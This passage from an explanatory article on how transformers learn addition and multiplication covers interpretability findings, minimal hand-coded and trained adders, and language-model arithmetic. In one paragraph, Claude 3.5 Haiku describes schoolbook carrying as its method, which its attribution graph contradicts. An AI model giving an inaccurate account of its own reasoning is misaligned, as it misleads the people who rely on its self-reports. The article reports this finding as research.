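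The trained model represents the digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. This shape comes from the same kind of waves as in modular addition. A wave that repeats every five digits sets the position around the pentagon, and a wave that alternates between even and odd selects the pentagon. The sum of two points on the prism determines the last digit of the product, because it fixes both digits' remainders after division by 5 and how many of them are odd. It doesn't always determine the tens digit. For example, the pairs 1, 2 and 6, 7 give the same sum, but their products are 2 and 42. The model's representation also includes a wave that repeats every ten digits, which separates these pairs. A later nonlinear step still has to turn the sum of vectors into a product.

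The waves fit the model well. Each fit used a constant and five waves to approximate ten values, one for each digit. The median share of variance explained was about 0.84 for the token vectors, 0.95 for the last MLP's output weights and 0.99 for the final vectors. For random values, the average would be 5/9, or about 0.56, because five waves can account for five of the nine independent ways in which ten values can vary around their mean. Using all the possible frequencies gave a perfect fit, as it would for any ten numbers.

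### Predicting the running total

The researchers also trained the two-layer model without any written working by giving it an additional target. They attached a linear readout to the outputs of two second-layer heads and trained each readout to predict the running total of the column the model was about to write. For 12 × 34, these totals would be 8, 10 and 4. The full loss was

loss on the answer + λ · average of (predicted total − true total)²,

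where λ sets the weight of the additional target. This model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early, as the ordinary model had, but went on to learn the middle ones.

Its first-layer attention patterns included a similar tree. But one second-layer head attended directly to all the operand digits needed for an answer digit, which would be hard to explain if the model only collected stored pairs. The two successful models therefore seem to use related but not identical methods.

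The evidence for the tree comes mainly from attention maps. Logit attributions, which estimate each operand digit's effect on the scores for an answer digit, and linear probes indicate that the model combines distant digits as multiplication requires. These methods don't show that the second layer depends on a particular stored pair, but a patch could test this. In 8331 × 5015, replacing only the hundreds column's stored pair of 3 and 5 with 4 and 5 should raise the running total from 19 to 24 and change the answer's hundreds digit from 9 to 4.

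The additional target is an intervention on training, not on the finished model. It shows that help with running totals is enough for this small model to learn multiplication, but not that the model whose working was removed during training passes its running totals between components.

### Spaces that leave room for a carry

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that a simpler change, putting a space token between neighbouring symbols, also helped. This lengthened 0123*0456=00056088 from 18 tokens to 35. The researchers trained six-layer, four-head models on a million products of four-digit numbers, with answers written starting with the most significant digit and no intermediate steps. Three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, and a single run without them reached 1%.

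The training data, both with and without spaces, contained more problems with many carries than random sampling would give. Models trained with spaces learned the outermost digits first, then the digits further in, and the two in the middle last. The model trained without spaces never learned the middle digits.

A likely explanation is that each space gives the model a position it can use mainly to compute the next digit. Without spaces, the model usually predicts a digit at the position of the previous one, so the vector there has to represent one digit while also helping to compute the next. But the spaces also nearly double the number of positions where the model can compute, and they may make the columns easier to align. Experiments with spaces only in the operands or only in the answer could help separate these explanations.

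### The carry as an angle

At the space before an answer digit, the vectors for different problems form a ring. For the thousands digit, the vectors after the fourth layer are ordered around the ring by incoming carry, so the carry acts like an angle. Problems with many carries cover more of the ring because they include more carry values. By the last layer, the vectors group by answer digit instead.

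This encodes more information than an adder needs. The incoming carry in the test data could be as high as 30, but at this position the model needs only the last digit of the running total. The model writes the most significant digit first, so it has already written every digit that the column's outgoing carry could affect.

To test whether the model uses the ring, the researchers patched the vector at the space before the thousands digit. They paired problems with a carry of 10 with problems with a carry of 5, matching the column sums as closely as possible. Copying the vector from the problem with a carry of 5 into its pair changed the answer digit as predicted in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching after the sixth layer wouldn't have been informative, since only the final readout follows it.

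They also varied the difference between the two carries. If the carry falls by 3, for example, the answer digit should also fall by 3, wrapping around from 0 to 9. For every difference they tried, the thousands digit changed by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases. The vector therefore holds more information than whether a carry is present.

The patching result doesn't show that the vector holds the carry separately from the running total. Suppose the column sum is 43 in both problems, with a carry of 10 in the first and 5 in the second. The totals are then 53 and 48, so the correct digits are 3 and 8. Patching the second problem's vector into the first should produce an 8 whether the vector holds the carry of 5 or the total of 48. Taking the vector from a problem with a column sum of 46 and a carry of 5 would distinguish the two possibilities. If the vector held only the carry, the patched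 model would compute 43 + 5 = 48 and still write 8, but if it held the total of 51, the model would write 1.

The patches worked less well in some other columns. For the ten-thousands digit, patching the space before it had no effect through the fourth layer. At the third and fourth layers, patching the space before the hundred-thousands digit worked instead, in 36% to 39% of cases. The hundred-thousands digit also depends on the carry into the ten-thousands column, because that carry affects the carry out of it. The model seems to compute the carry at this earlier position and then copy it to the later one, though the researchers did not identify the heads that would copy it.

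Most of the remaining errors were in the two middle digits, and nearly all were off by exactly one. In Kruthoff's adders, such errors were good evidence of a missing carry. Here they are more ambiguous. The model's token vectors place the digits in order around a circle, so a slightly wrong angle could produce a neighbouring digit even if the carry was right.

### Comparison with the schoolbook method

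The two studies cover different parts of the column method:

| Part of the method | Model trained with disappearing working | Model trained with spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Select digit pairs | Attention maps show heads storing and collecting pairs | Responsible heads unknown |
| Multiply each pair | Heads add digit vectors, which a later step must convert to products | Not traced |
| Add the products in a column | Probes support a combination of the required products | Patches can't separate the running total from the carry |
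| Handle carries | The tree can supply products from lower columns | Patches change digits by the amounts that different carries would |

No single model has been shown to contain the whole hand-designed method. Pair selection looks most like that method in the model whose working was removed during training, and the best causal evidence about carries comes from the model trained with spaces.

Neither model clearly handles carries by the schoolbook method either. On paper, each column passes one number to the next higher column. The attention tree could instead supply the lower products again for each answer digit, letting the model recalculate the carry. In the spaced model, the carry into the ten-thousands column seems to travel from a higher answer digit to a lower one, the order in which the model writes them. A designer could choose these methods, but they don't directly copy long multiplication.

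### What training has to supply

Models can learn multiplication without written working or spaces. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy on products of five-digit numbers by using deeper models, reversed answers and a larger share of easy problems, in which one operand had at most one nonzero digit. Without the extra easy problems, accuracy was 8.7%. They also compared models of different depths, apparently with the same mix of problems. Models that wrote answers in reverse reached 0% with one layer, 33.6% with two and 97.4% with four. Models that wrote the leading digit first needed more depth and reached 79.1% with 12 layers.

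Another approach lets the model write out its intermediate steps when it answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on examples that only sometimes included these steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, then raised accuracy from about 0% to 100%, even when only 10% or 25% of the examples had included the steps. This doesn't show that a model can do the steps internally, because the successful answers can include them.

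Theory explains why removing the working gradually can help on a simpler task. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the parity of a hidden set of k bits, which is whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd. Under the conditions of an earlier theorem, gradient training on answers alone can't reliably learn this from a polynomial number of examples. But if the working combines the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, a simplified transformer can learn one level of this tree per layer as training removes the levels one at a time. This takes log₂ k layers and the same number of training stages, so four of each when k is 16.

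The proof concerns parity rather than multiplication, and it depends on a special attention mask and fixed MLPs. It makes the attention tree less surprising, because a model trained without intermediate answers may have to compute them in successive layers. It doesn't imply that multiplication is equally hard to learn from answers alone, and Qiu and colleagues' results with easy problems suggest that it isn't at these lengths.

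The researchers who found the tree say ordinary training fails to connect distant digits. Wei (2026) counters in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distance comes from writing the problem as a line of tokens. If the products of binary digits are arranged in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A small network that repeatedly updates this grid learned the rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and got every tested product right up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned individual steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger numbers.

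Like the addition results with coupled positions, this supports the claim that layout affects difficulty. But the grid already contains every digit product, and the training examples were single steps of the correct algorithm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a network would discover long multiplication if it were trained only on answers.

The significance of a model's resemblance to the hand design depends on what the training recipe supplied. The additional target trains the model to compute the running total, so finding that quantity in the model is unsurprising. Disappearing working supplies row products and their running totals, but not the attention tree's arrangement by answer column. Spaces supply no intermediate values, so the carry code in the model trained with them is better evidence that a model can learn such a quantity without being explicitly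 trained to compute it. To learn which aids lead to a column method, researchers would need to train the same architecture with each aid separately, from many random starts, and run the same patches on all the accurate models.

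## Counting parameters: the smallest hand-coded and trained adders

People have also compared hand-designed and trained adders by how many parameters, or separate weights, each needs. In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos used the same prompt to ask two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest possible transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then made the task a public challenge, AdderBoard, which lists trained and hand-coded models in separate tables.

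The parameter counts in both tables fell quickly. A copy from April 2026 lists a hand-coded adder with 10 parameters and a trained one with 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) had reported a trained adder with 57 parameters in March, but the April table includes only its earlier version with 67. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-coded adder with 5 parameters and gave the previous record as 10 under strict counting, or a disputed 6.

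### The rules and the count

An AdderBoard entry must have at least one self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The program that runs the model may not pair up digits or track carries. Trained entries may use any learning algorithm that isn't specific to addition. The test has 10,000 random sums and 10 edge cases, including the longest possible carry cascades.

A model can pass the 99% threshold without handling long carry cascades. If it missed every carry passing through three or more columns, it would still get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right, and the edge cases are only a thousandth of the test. A perfect score on all 10,010 sums is better evidence that a model handles cascades, and the smallest entries in both tables have one.

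AdderBoard counts unique parameters, so a matrix that a model uses in three places counts once. Position codes count only if they are learned. Aligning the columns, one of the three jobs in addition, can therefore add almost nothing to the count. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest with a stricter rule, which also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants.

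### Five parameters and a repeating position code

Ganesan's adder came from an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which designed it from the challenge's rules in eight minutes. The input has both operands with their units digits first and a 0 after each one. The position code is an angle that repeats every 11 tokens, so all digits of a column share an angle. With three-digit operands the code would repeat every four tokens, and 653 + 049 would look like this after two answer digits:

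| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 0° | 90° |

The angles do the work of the labels in Cho and colleagues' provable adder, but only because the operands always have the same length.

The latest token is at 90°, and the hundreds column is one step further on, at 180°. One head attends to the two tokens there, 6 and 0, and doubling their average of 3 gives the digit sum, 6. The other head attends to the tokens at 90°, which are 5, 4 and the answer digit 0. From these the network computes (5 + 4 − 0)/3 = 3, a third of the difference used in the provable adder's carry test. A gate that switches at 1.5 turns this 3 into a carry of 1.

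The score for each candidate digit k is then

cos(36° × (digit sum + carry − k)).

Here the total is 7, so the digit 7 scores 1 and its neighbours 6 and 8 score 0.81. Trained networks use the same readout for modular addition. The modulus here is 10, so totals of 2 and 12 give the same digit.

The five parameters are the 36° step, the sharpness of the attention, the sharpness of the gate, the gate's threshold and the doubling factor. The extra zeros add an empty column at each end, so the units digit receives no carry and the leading digit is just the carry. The design answered all 10,010 sums correctly in each of three tests, which used different sets of random problems.

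Its two heads fetch the same digits as the provable adder's heads. The agent was given only the rules, though its training data may have included similar designs. This match suggests that the format allows few simple alternatives, which makes it less surprising when training finds the same heads.

In the next session, an agent reduced the parameter count to one by moving four of the five weights into the program as constants. Ganesan's stricter counter, which includes constants that act as weights, still gave five.

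### Powers of ten and no carries

A hand-coded adder with 36 parameters works quite differently. It reads and writes numbers in the ordinary order, padded with zeros, and adds them as whole numbers. Its designer, listed on the board as alexlitz, explains it in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*.

The design relies on ALiBi, a position method that lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. If each token of distance lowers the score by ln 10, it divides the attention weight by 10. The digits of a number, from first to last, therefore get weights in the ratio 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on, which matches their place values. The plus and equals signs restart this sequence, and padding keeps them evenly spaced so that digits in the same column get the same weight in both numbers.

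The last layer has one head, which attends equally to every token and averages the weighted digits. Answer digits count as negative, so the average is proportional to the part of the sum that the model has yet to write. (An average shrinks as the line grows, so the design shrinks the numbers it compares with by the same factor.)

To choose a digit, the model compares this remainder with k + ½ times the current place value for every k from 0 to 9, and writes the k that gives the closest match. For 653 + 049 = 0702, the remainder at the hundreds digit is 702. It is 48 away from 750 and 52 away from 650, so the model writes 7. Subtracting 700 leaves 2. At the tens digit, the closest candidate is 5, which stands for 0. At the units digit, 2 is equally far from 1.5 and 2.5, so the design has to round up to write 2.

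No part of this network computes a column's digit sum or a carry, so one activation has to hold an 11-digit total. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits, so the model uses 64-bit numbers. The designer doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large scores would make training unstable and partly because almost nobody trains at that precision.

The hand-coded adder's size also depends on what counts as a parameter. The designer gets 95 by counting every nonzero weight, and 36 by leaving out identity mappings, which copy a value unchanged. The header of a later version of the code, *TinyAdder*, gives 9 after merging repeated values, and describes this as pushing the rules.

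### Inside the 57-parameter trained adder

Zarechnev and Claude's model has one layer, one head and an MLP with two hidden units. It writes the units digit first. Each token's vector has five entries, two for the digit and three for the position. The parameters divide as follows:

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Arc that holds the ten digits | 3 |
| Positions of the equals sign and the leading answer digit | 6 |
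| Shared query and key matrix, with a rotation | 13 |
| Attention output | 10 |
| First MLP layer | 10 |
| One matrix for attention values, MLP output and readout | 10 |
| Normalization | 5 |

The three arc parameters are a radius, a starting angle and a step between digits. The trained step is about 7.7°, so the digits from 0 to 9 span 69.3° of a circle. The 5-parameter design uses a full circle, where 9 and 0 are neighbours, but here they are at opposite ends of the arc, so the network needs a nonlinear operation to turn a total of 12 into a 2.

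Attention depends only on position. Corresponding digits of both operands and the answer share a position code, which again identifies the columns. Queries and keys come from the same matrix, so attention between two positions would be symmetric without a learned rotation of 28°. The rotation lets an answer digit attend to the next column instead of its own. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about the earlier version, describes the head as splitting its attention about equally between two operand digits. The average of their points on the arc then encodes their sum.

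The two hidden units detect carries. With one unit, the model got only 60% of tokens right. Whether a carry comes into the new column depends on the column below, so the head must give some weight to that column's digits as well as the new column's. The interactive page's explanation is therefore incomplete, because it describes the units as checking whether the new column's digits reach 10, which only determines whether that column overflows.

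The write-up gives two accounts of how the 57-parameter model handles carries. The introduction says that a one-layer model can't pass carries through its earlier answers because it hasn't generated them yet, so it has to look ahead at the operands. A later section says that the 57-parameter model does pass carries through its earlier answers, and calls this a new mechanism that appeared when the matrices had to share weights. The README of Zarechnev's code repository, *MicroAdder* (under the account name evindor), lists the same components but doesn't trace a carry through them.

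The architecture favours the later account. The introduction's argument fails for this format because the model has already written the lower answer digits when it needs their carries. Working from the operands alone would also be very hard. Attention ignores the digits' values, so the head produces a fixed weighted sum of them at each answer position. To resolve every carry cascade, the weights would have to fall about tenfold with each lower column, as in the 36-parameter design. For 9999999999 + 1, the units digit would then have about a billionth of the top column's weight, too little to affect the sum in 32-bit arithmetic. The model still gets the longest cascades right, so at ordinary precision it must be using earlier answer digits, at least in those cases. Changing an answer digit before the model writes the next one would test this directly.

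Even so, this adder differs from the two-head design. Its attention output passes through a bottleneck that carries only one number, while the provable adder's heads deliver two, one for each column. One number can be enough if the head gives one column about ten times the weight of the other, so a trained adder can combine functions that the designed heads perform separately.

### Learned place values

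Ziming Liu gives a closer match between designed and trained weights in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026). Liu replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine each column with its neighbours using the same weights everywhere. In the hand design, a column's digit sum has a weight of 1, the sum one column down 0.1 and the sum two columns down 0.01. For the hundreds digit of 653 + 049, this gives

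6 + 0.9 + 0.12 = 7.02,

and the whole part of the result is the answer digit. For the tens it gives 9 + 1.2 = 10.2, so the digit is 0 and a carry goes up.

The method fails when both lower columns sum to 9 and a carry arrives from below them. Liu puts its accuracy at 99.5%, high enough to meet AdderBoard's threshold, but on random digits that is the accuracy for a single answer digit. A ten-digit sum has eight places where this failure can occur, so the method would get about 96.4% of whole sums right.

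Liu then trained a network with two blocks, each a convolution followed by an MLP. In the first block, the learned weights were similar for the two digits in each column and had a ratio of roughly 1:10:100 across columns. The second block extends the network's reach to five columns, so the network may handle cascades that the hand design misses.

Training produced this ratio without being given it, so the ratio is better evidence than a similar attention pattern. But Liu chose the three-column window after working out the design, and the network receives the digits as numbers, already paired by column. The result shows that training can find place values once a person has supplied the alignment and the range. The model also has no attention, so it doesn't qualify under AdderBoard's rules.

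### What the gap in size shows

Zarechnev and Claude call the difference in size between trained and hand-coded adders a "discoverability gap". Their trained adder has 57 parameters, about 1.4 times as many as the hand-coded models of 36 to 40 parameters they compare it with, and they attribute the difference to not knowing the solution in advance. Compared with Ganesan's five-parameter adder, the ratio is about 11. The ratio is larger only because the hand-coded design is smaller, since the trained model and its training are the same in both comparisons.

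A hand-coded record shows only that its parameter count is enough for addition, and a trained record shows only that training has worked at that size, so smaller adders of both kinds may be possible. Some AdderBoard entries went far below 800 parameters, roughly the size below which several other participants had seen accuracy collapse.

The training recipe accounts for some of this, so a record for trained adders partly reflects how much effort people put into training. At 75 parameters, Zarechnev and Claude got a working adder from only about one random start in ten. When they filled 80% of the early training data with carry-heavy sums and then reduced that share on a fixed schedule, all three starts at 74 parameters worked. In another experiment from 2026, a 296-parameter model trained directly on ten-digit sums struggled to get past 97% accuracy, but exceeded 99% when it was first trained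 on sums of 2 to 10 digits.

The ratio can also compare models that use different methods. The 36-parameter adder in Zarechnev and Claude's baseline computes whole totals in double precision, while their own model works column by column, so the size of one is weak evidence of how many parameters the other's method needs. Papailiopoulos seems right to make the more modest point that hand-coded models can be smaller because training doesn't have to find them.

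Size is also poor evidence that the trained and hand-coded adders are alike, because people borrowed ideas from one table for the other. Zarechnev and Claude took the rotation between queries and keys from a hand-coded 40-parameter model. This saved them 11 parameters, but that similarity came from a person rather than from training. Both tables list many of the same devices, such as periodic position codes and shared matrices, though they don't show who borrowed from whom.

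Other constraints were based on what training had already produced. An earlier version could place its digits on an ellipse, but the learned axis ratio was 1.005, so Zarechnev and Claude made it a circle. They removed one query-key dimension because its learned weights were almost zero. Both simplifications reflect what training learned. But Zarechnev and Claude also tied two matrices that were dissimilar (cosine similarity −0.30), and training produced a different solution that worked. We therefore can't tell from the finished 57-parameter model which of its regularities training would have produced without the constraints.

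### Averaging trained and constructed weights

A much stronger comparison exists for another task. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave transformers a list of example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow an unknown linear rule, and had them predict y for a new x. They first constructed weights for a single attention layer that carries out one step of gradient descent, the usual method for fitting such a rule. Starting from a rule that always predicts 0, one step on N examples with step size η gives the prediction

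(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

Attention can compute this directly because it adds up the yᵢ, each weighted by how well xᵢ matches x. The layer has to be linear, so it omits the step that makes attention weights sum to 1.

Such a layer, trained from random weights, made nearly the same predictions as the construction on 10,000 new tasks, and its predictions responded to changes in x in nearly the same way. Both also got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range.

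Two different methods could still pass those tests, so von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights themselves. In a linear layer, one can multiply one pair of matrices by a number and divide another pair by it without changing the output. After correcting for this scaling, they averaged the trained and constructed weights entry by entry:

θ_average = (θ_trained + θ_constructed)/2.

The averaged network had the same loss as both originals. Averaging normally ruins performance when two networks store their methods differently, so this is strong evidence that training had found the constructed weights, up to scale. Matching weights, with trivial differences removed, is the strictest of the four kinds of resemblance.

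The test gets harder with depth. For a two-layer model that applied the same weights twice, averaging still worked with a variant of gradient descent that had an extra learned correction. For five layers with separate weights, the model's predictions again matched the variant's almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues attributed this to their simple correction for scale and left finding a better one as an open problem, so a failed average is weak evidence that a model uses a different method.

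Success on a small model also doesn't carry over to large ones. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) questions whether real language models' weights are nearly as sparse as the constructed ones, and whether groups of weights would stay constant during training, as the constructions require.

Nobody appears to have published this test for addition. AdderBoard has no hand-coded and trained models with the same shape. Some of the most similar entries are one-layer Qwen3 models with three entries per vector, but the hand-coded one has four heads and the trained ones have one. To run the test, someone would have to hand-code an adder in a trained model's exact shape, including its activation function and normalization.

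Researchers comparing a trained adder with a hand-coded one would also have to undo other weight changes that don't affect the answers, such as reordered heads or rotated vectors. A network with five entries per vector and one or two heads has far fewer such changes to search through than the 512-entry model that Cho and colleagues compared with their design. If the weights of a trained adder and a hand-coded one could be averaged without losing accuracy on long cascades of carries, that would be stronger evidence of their similarity than any parameter count.

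## Language models trained on general text

The adders discussed so far learned little besides arithmetic. A general language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, from whatever sums, prices, dates and code the text contains. Nobody aligned the digits in its training examples or balanced how often they require carries, so a match with a hand-made design would owe less to human help than the matches in small adders do.

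The tokens complicate the comparison. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, puts several digits in one token, as the Llama 3 models do. GPT-J does this for numbers up to 361. Such a model answers 36 + 59 in one step, so it can't be using the two-head design, which works out a carry from answer digits that are already finished. The task is more like modular addition, where each number is also one token, except that the total doesn't wrap around.

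### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models use an algorithm for arithmetic or remember the answers, and concluded that the models do neither. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main results are for Llama 3 8B.

Swapping in activations from other problems revealed a circuit in which a few heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when averages replaced everything outside it. Only about 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, had to stay active.

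Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons against the two operands and found simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first operand is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number, or when the two operands are equal. The problem 226 − 68 matches several such patterns, and each matching neuron adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Their classifier assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

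The researchers tested the rules by switching off neurons. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually lowered it less on other problems. Switching off the neurons whose rules fit a particular problem also did much more harm than switching off the same number of other neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons took on their final rules gradually during training, and the researchers saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

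The rules are looser than they sound. People defined the types after looking at the neurons, and a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted. A rule about the result also describes only when a neuron is active. It leaves out the hardest part, which is how the network combines 226 and 68 so that a neuron can respond to their difference.

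### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how language models combine the two numbers in a sum. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In all three, the vector for a number a is close to a fixed matrix times

(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

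The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, but this representation combines the line with four circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock account of modular addition. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to a number turns it by 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to a full turn plus 180°, which is the angle of 5. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle of 95.

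The evidence for the helix comes from interventions. The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then patched in a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't due to a helix being flexible enough to fit any data.

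Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm, but they infer the rotation from its inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

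### A rough size and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To make an attribution graph, researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs that is easier to interpret because each unit tends to respond to one recognizable thing. They then trace which units contributed to a particular output.

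The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other deals only with the last digits. A unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorized addition table and leads to an answer that ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path computes a carry. The rough path works with the full numbers, so its estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The estimate can be imprecise, because any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

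When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph shows no such steps. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but learned to add by getting answers right, and nothing in training forces its explanation to match its method. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that it uses a human design.

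An attribution graph is better evidence than a probe because it traces contributions to the output. But it traces them through a stand-in for the original model, so researchers need to confirm the graph by intervening on the original. Each graph also covers only one prompt.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The three accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels. The circle with period 10 holds the last digit, so a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could be reading that circle. The circle with period 100 and the straight component hold the rough size, so a neuron that responds to results between 90 and 100 could be reading those. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the most important neurons as sums of straight terms and waves with the helix's four periods. Replacing the real values with these fits kept about 75% of the performance. Many of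 the narrow rules may therefore result from neurons applying a threshold to a wave.

A simple calculation shows how the parts depend on each other. Suppose the output gave each candidate answer to 36 + 59 one cosine score per circle, as in modular addition, with equal weights:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
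| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles clearly distinguish the correct answer from 94 but only weakly from 85, and only the straight component distinguishes it from 195. A noisy model of this kind should mostly make errors of ten, as GPT-J did. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

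An answer that is ten too low could also come from a dropped carry, which is how Kruthoff explained similar errors in small models trained to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation on GPT-J. If the model were dropping carries, its answers should be ten too low mainly when the units digits produce a carry. But carries were not significantly more common in the sums where its answer was ten too low than in the other sums it got wrong. This is evidence against GPT-J adding column by column.

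Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, sorted addition neurons in Llama 3 8B using the rule types of Nikankin and colleagues. The most common rules concerned digit patterns in the result (808 neurons), its remainder (596) and its range (387). Fewer neurons followed rules about a single operand's digits (222) or range (167). Most of the neurons in these late layers therefore respond to the sum, as expected if earlier layers have already combined the operands.

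Researchers still disagree about whether the computation follows an order. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe stages, with one set of MLPs building the sum and another reading it. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement. It may explain part of it, because the stages are clearest in GPT-J, while the rules come mainly from Llama, where the helix for the sum fits worst.

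Patching only part of a helix could distinguish these methods from schoolbook addition. In 36 + 59, an experimenter could replace the period-2, period-5 and period-10 circles for 59 with those for 50 and leave the rest of the helix unchanged. The last digit of the answer should then be 6. A model that adds column by column would also lose the carry and answer 86. A model that combines a last digit with a rough size would still estimate a total in the nineties and answer 96.

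### A carry that comes in degrees

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 read and write one digit per token, so the column problem applies to them again. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers, written with the leading digit first, and repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT. They propose that these models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down.

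They call this quantity the carry potential. It is the digit sum of the next lower column divided by 10, plus that of the column below divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, it is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. Liu's hand design used the same place-value weights. On this account, carry cascades are hard because their carry potentials are close to a whole number. The potential for the hundreds digit is 1.02 in 653 + 049 and 0.99 in 653 + 046, so only the first sum has a carry into the hundreds column.

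If the estimate has random noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of the potential and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The errors of Qwen3-4B fitted this curve with σ near 0.05 (R² = 0.80). At that noise level, a potential of 1.02 gives a wrong carry about a third of the time, and one of 1.51 practically never. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

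The error curve is less specific to the noise model than it seems. Baeumel and colleagues described a rule that predicts the likelier carry from the next column alone. With three numbers, this rule fails when the next column sums to 9 or 19 and receives no carry, or sums to 8 or 18 and receives a carry of 2. In all these cases the potential is within 0.1 of a whole number, where the noise model also predicts nearly all errors. Within that band, the noise model predicts that errors become rarer with distance from the whole number, but the one-column rule does not.

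Most of the internal evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the final layer. Probes recovered the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%. The carry appears to be the weaker signal, because when the researchers used probes to correct the model's answers, supplying the true carry raised accuracy per digit from 86.7% to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

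They also pushed final-layer activations from a group of sums with carry 1 and answer digit 4 towards a group with carry 2 and answer digit 5. Borderline cases switched with a smaller push than clear ones. But the two groups differ in answer digit as well as carry, so a push towards "5" just before the output would change a 4 into a 5 whether or not the direction represents a carry.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues found the same error pattern in an incompletely trained version of one of Quirke and colleagues' small adders. Its activations formed continuous bridges between neighbouring answer digits, while those of a fully trained version formed more separate clusters. This is consistent with the yes-or-no carry signal in the accurate small adders. A specialized adder may use a graded carry at first and stop using it after enough training.

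### Sums in symbols, words and code

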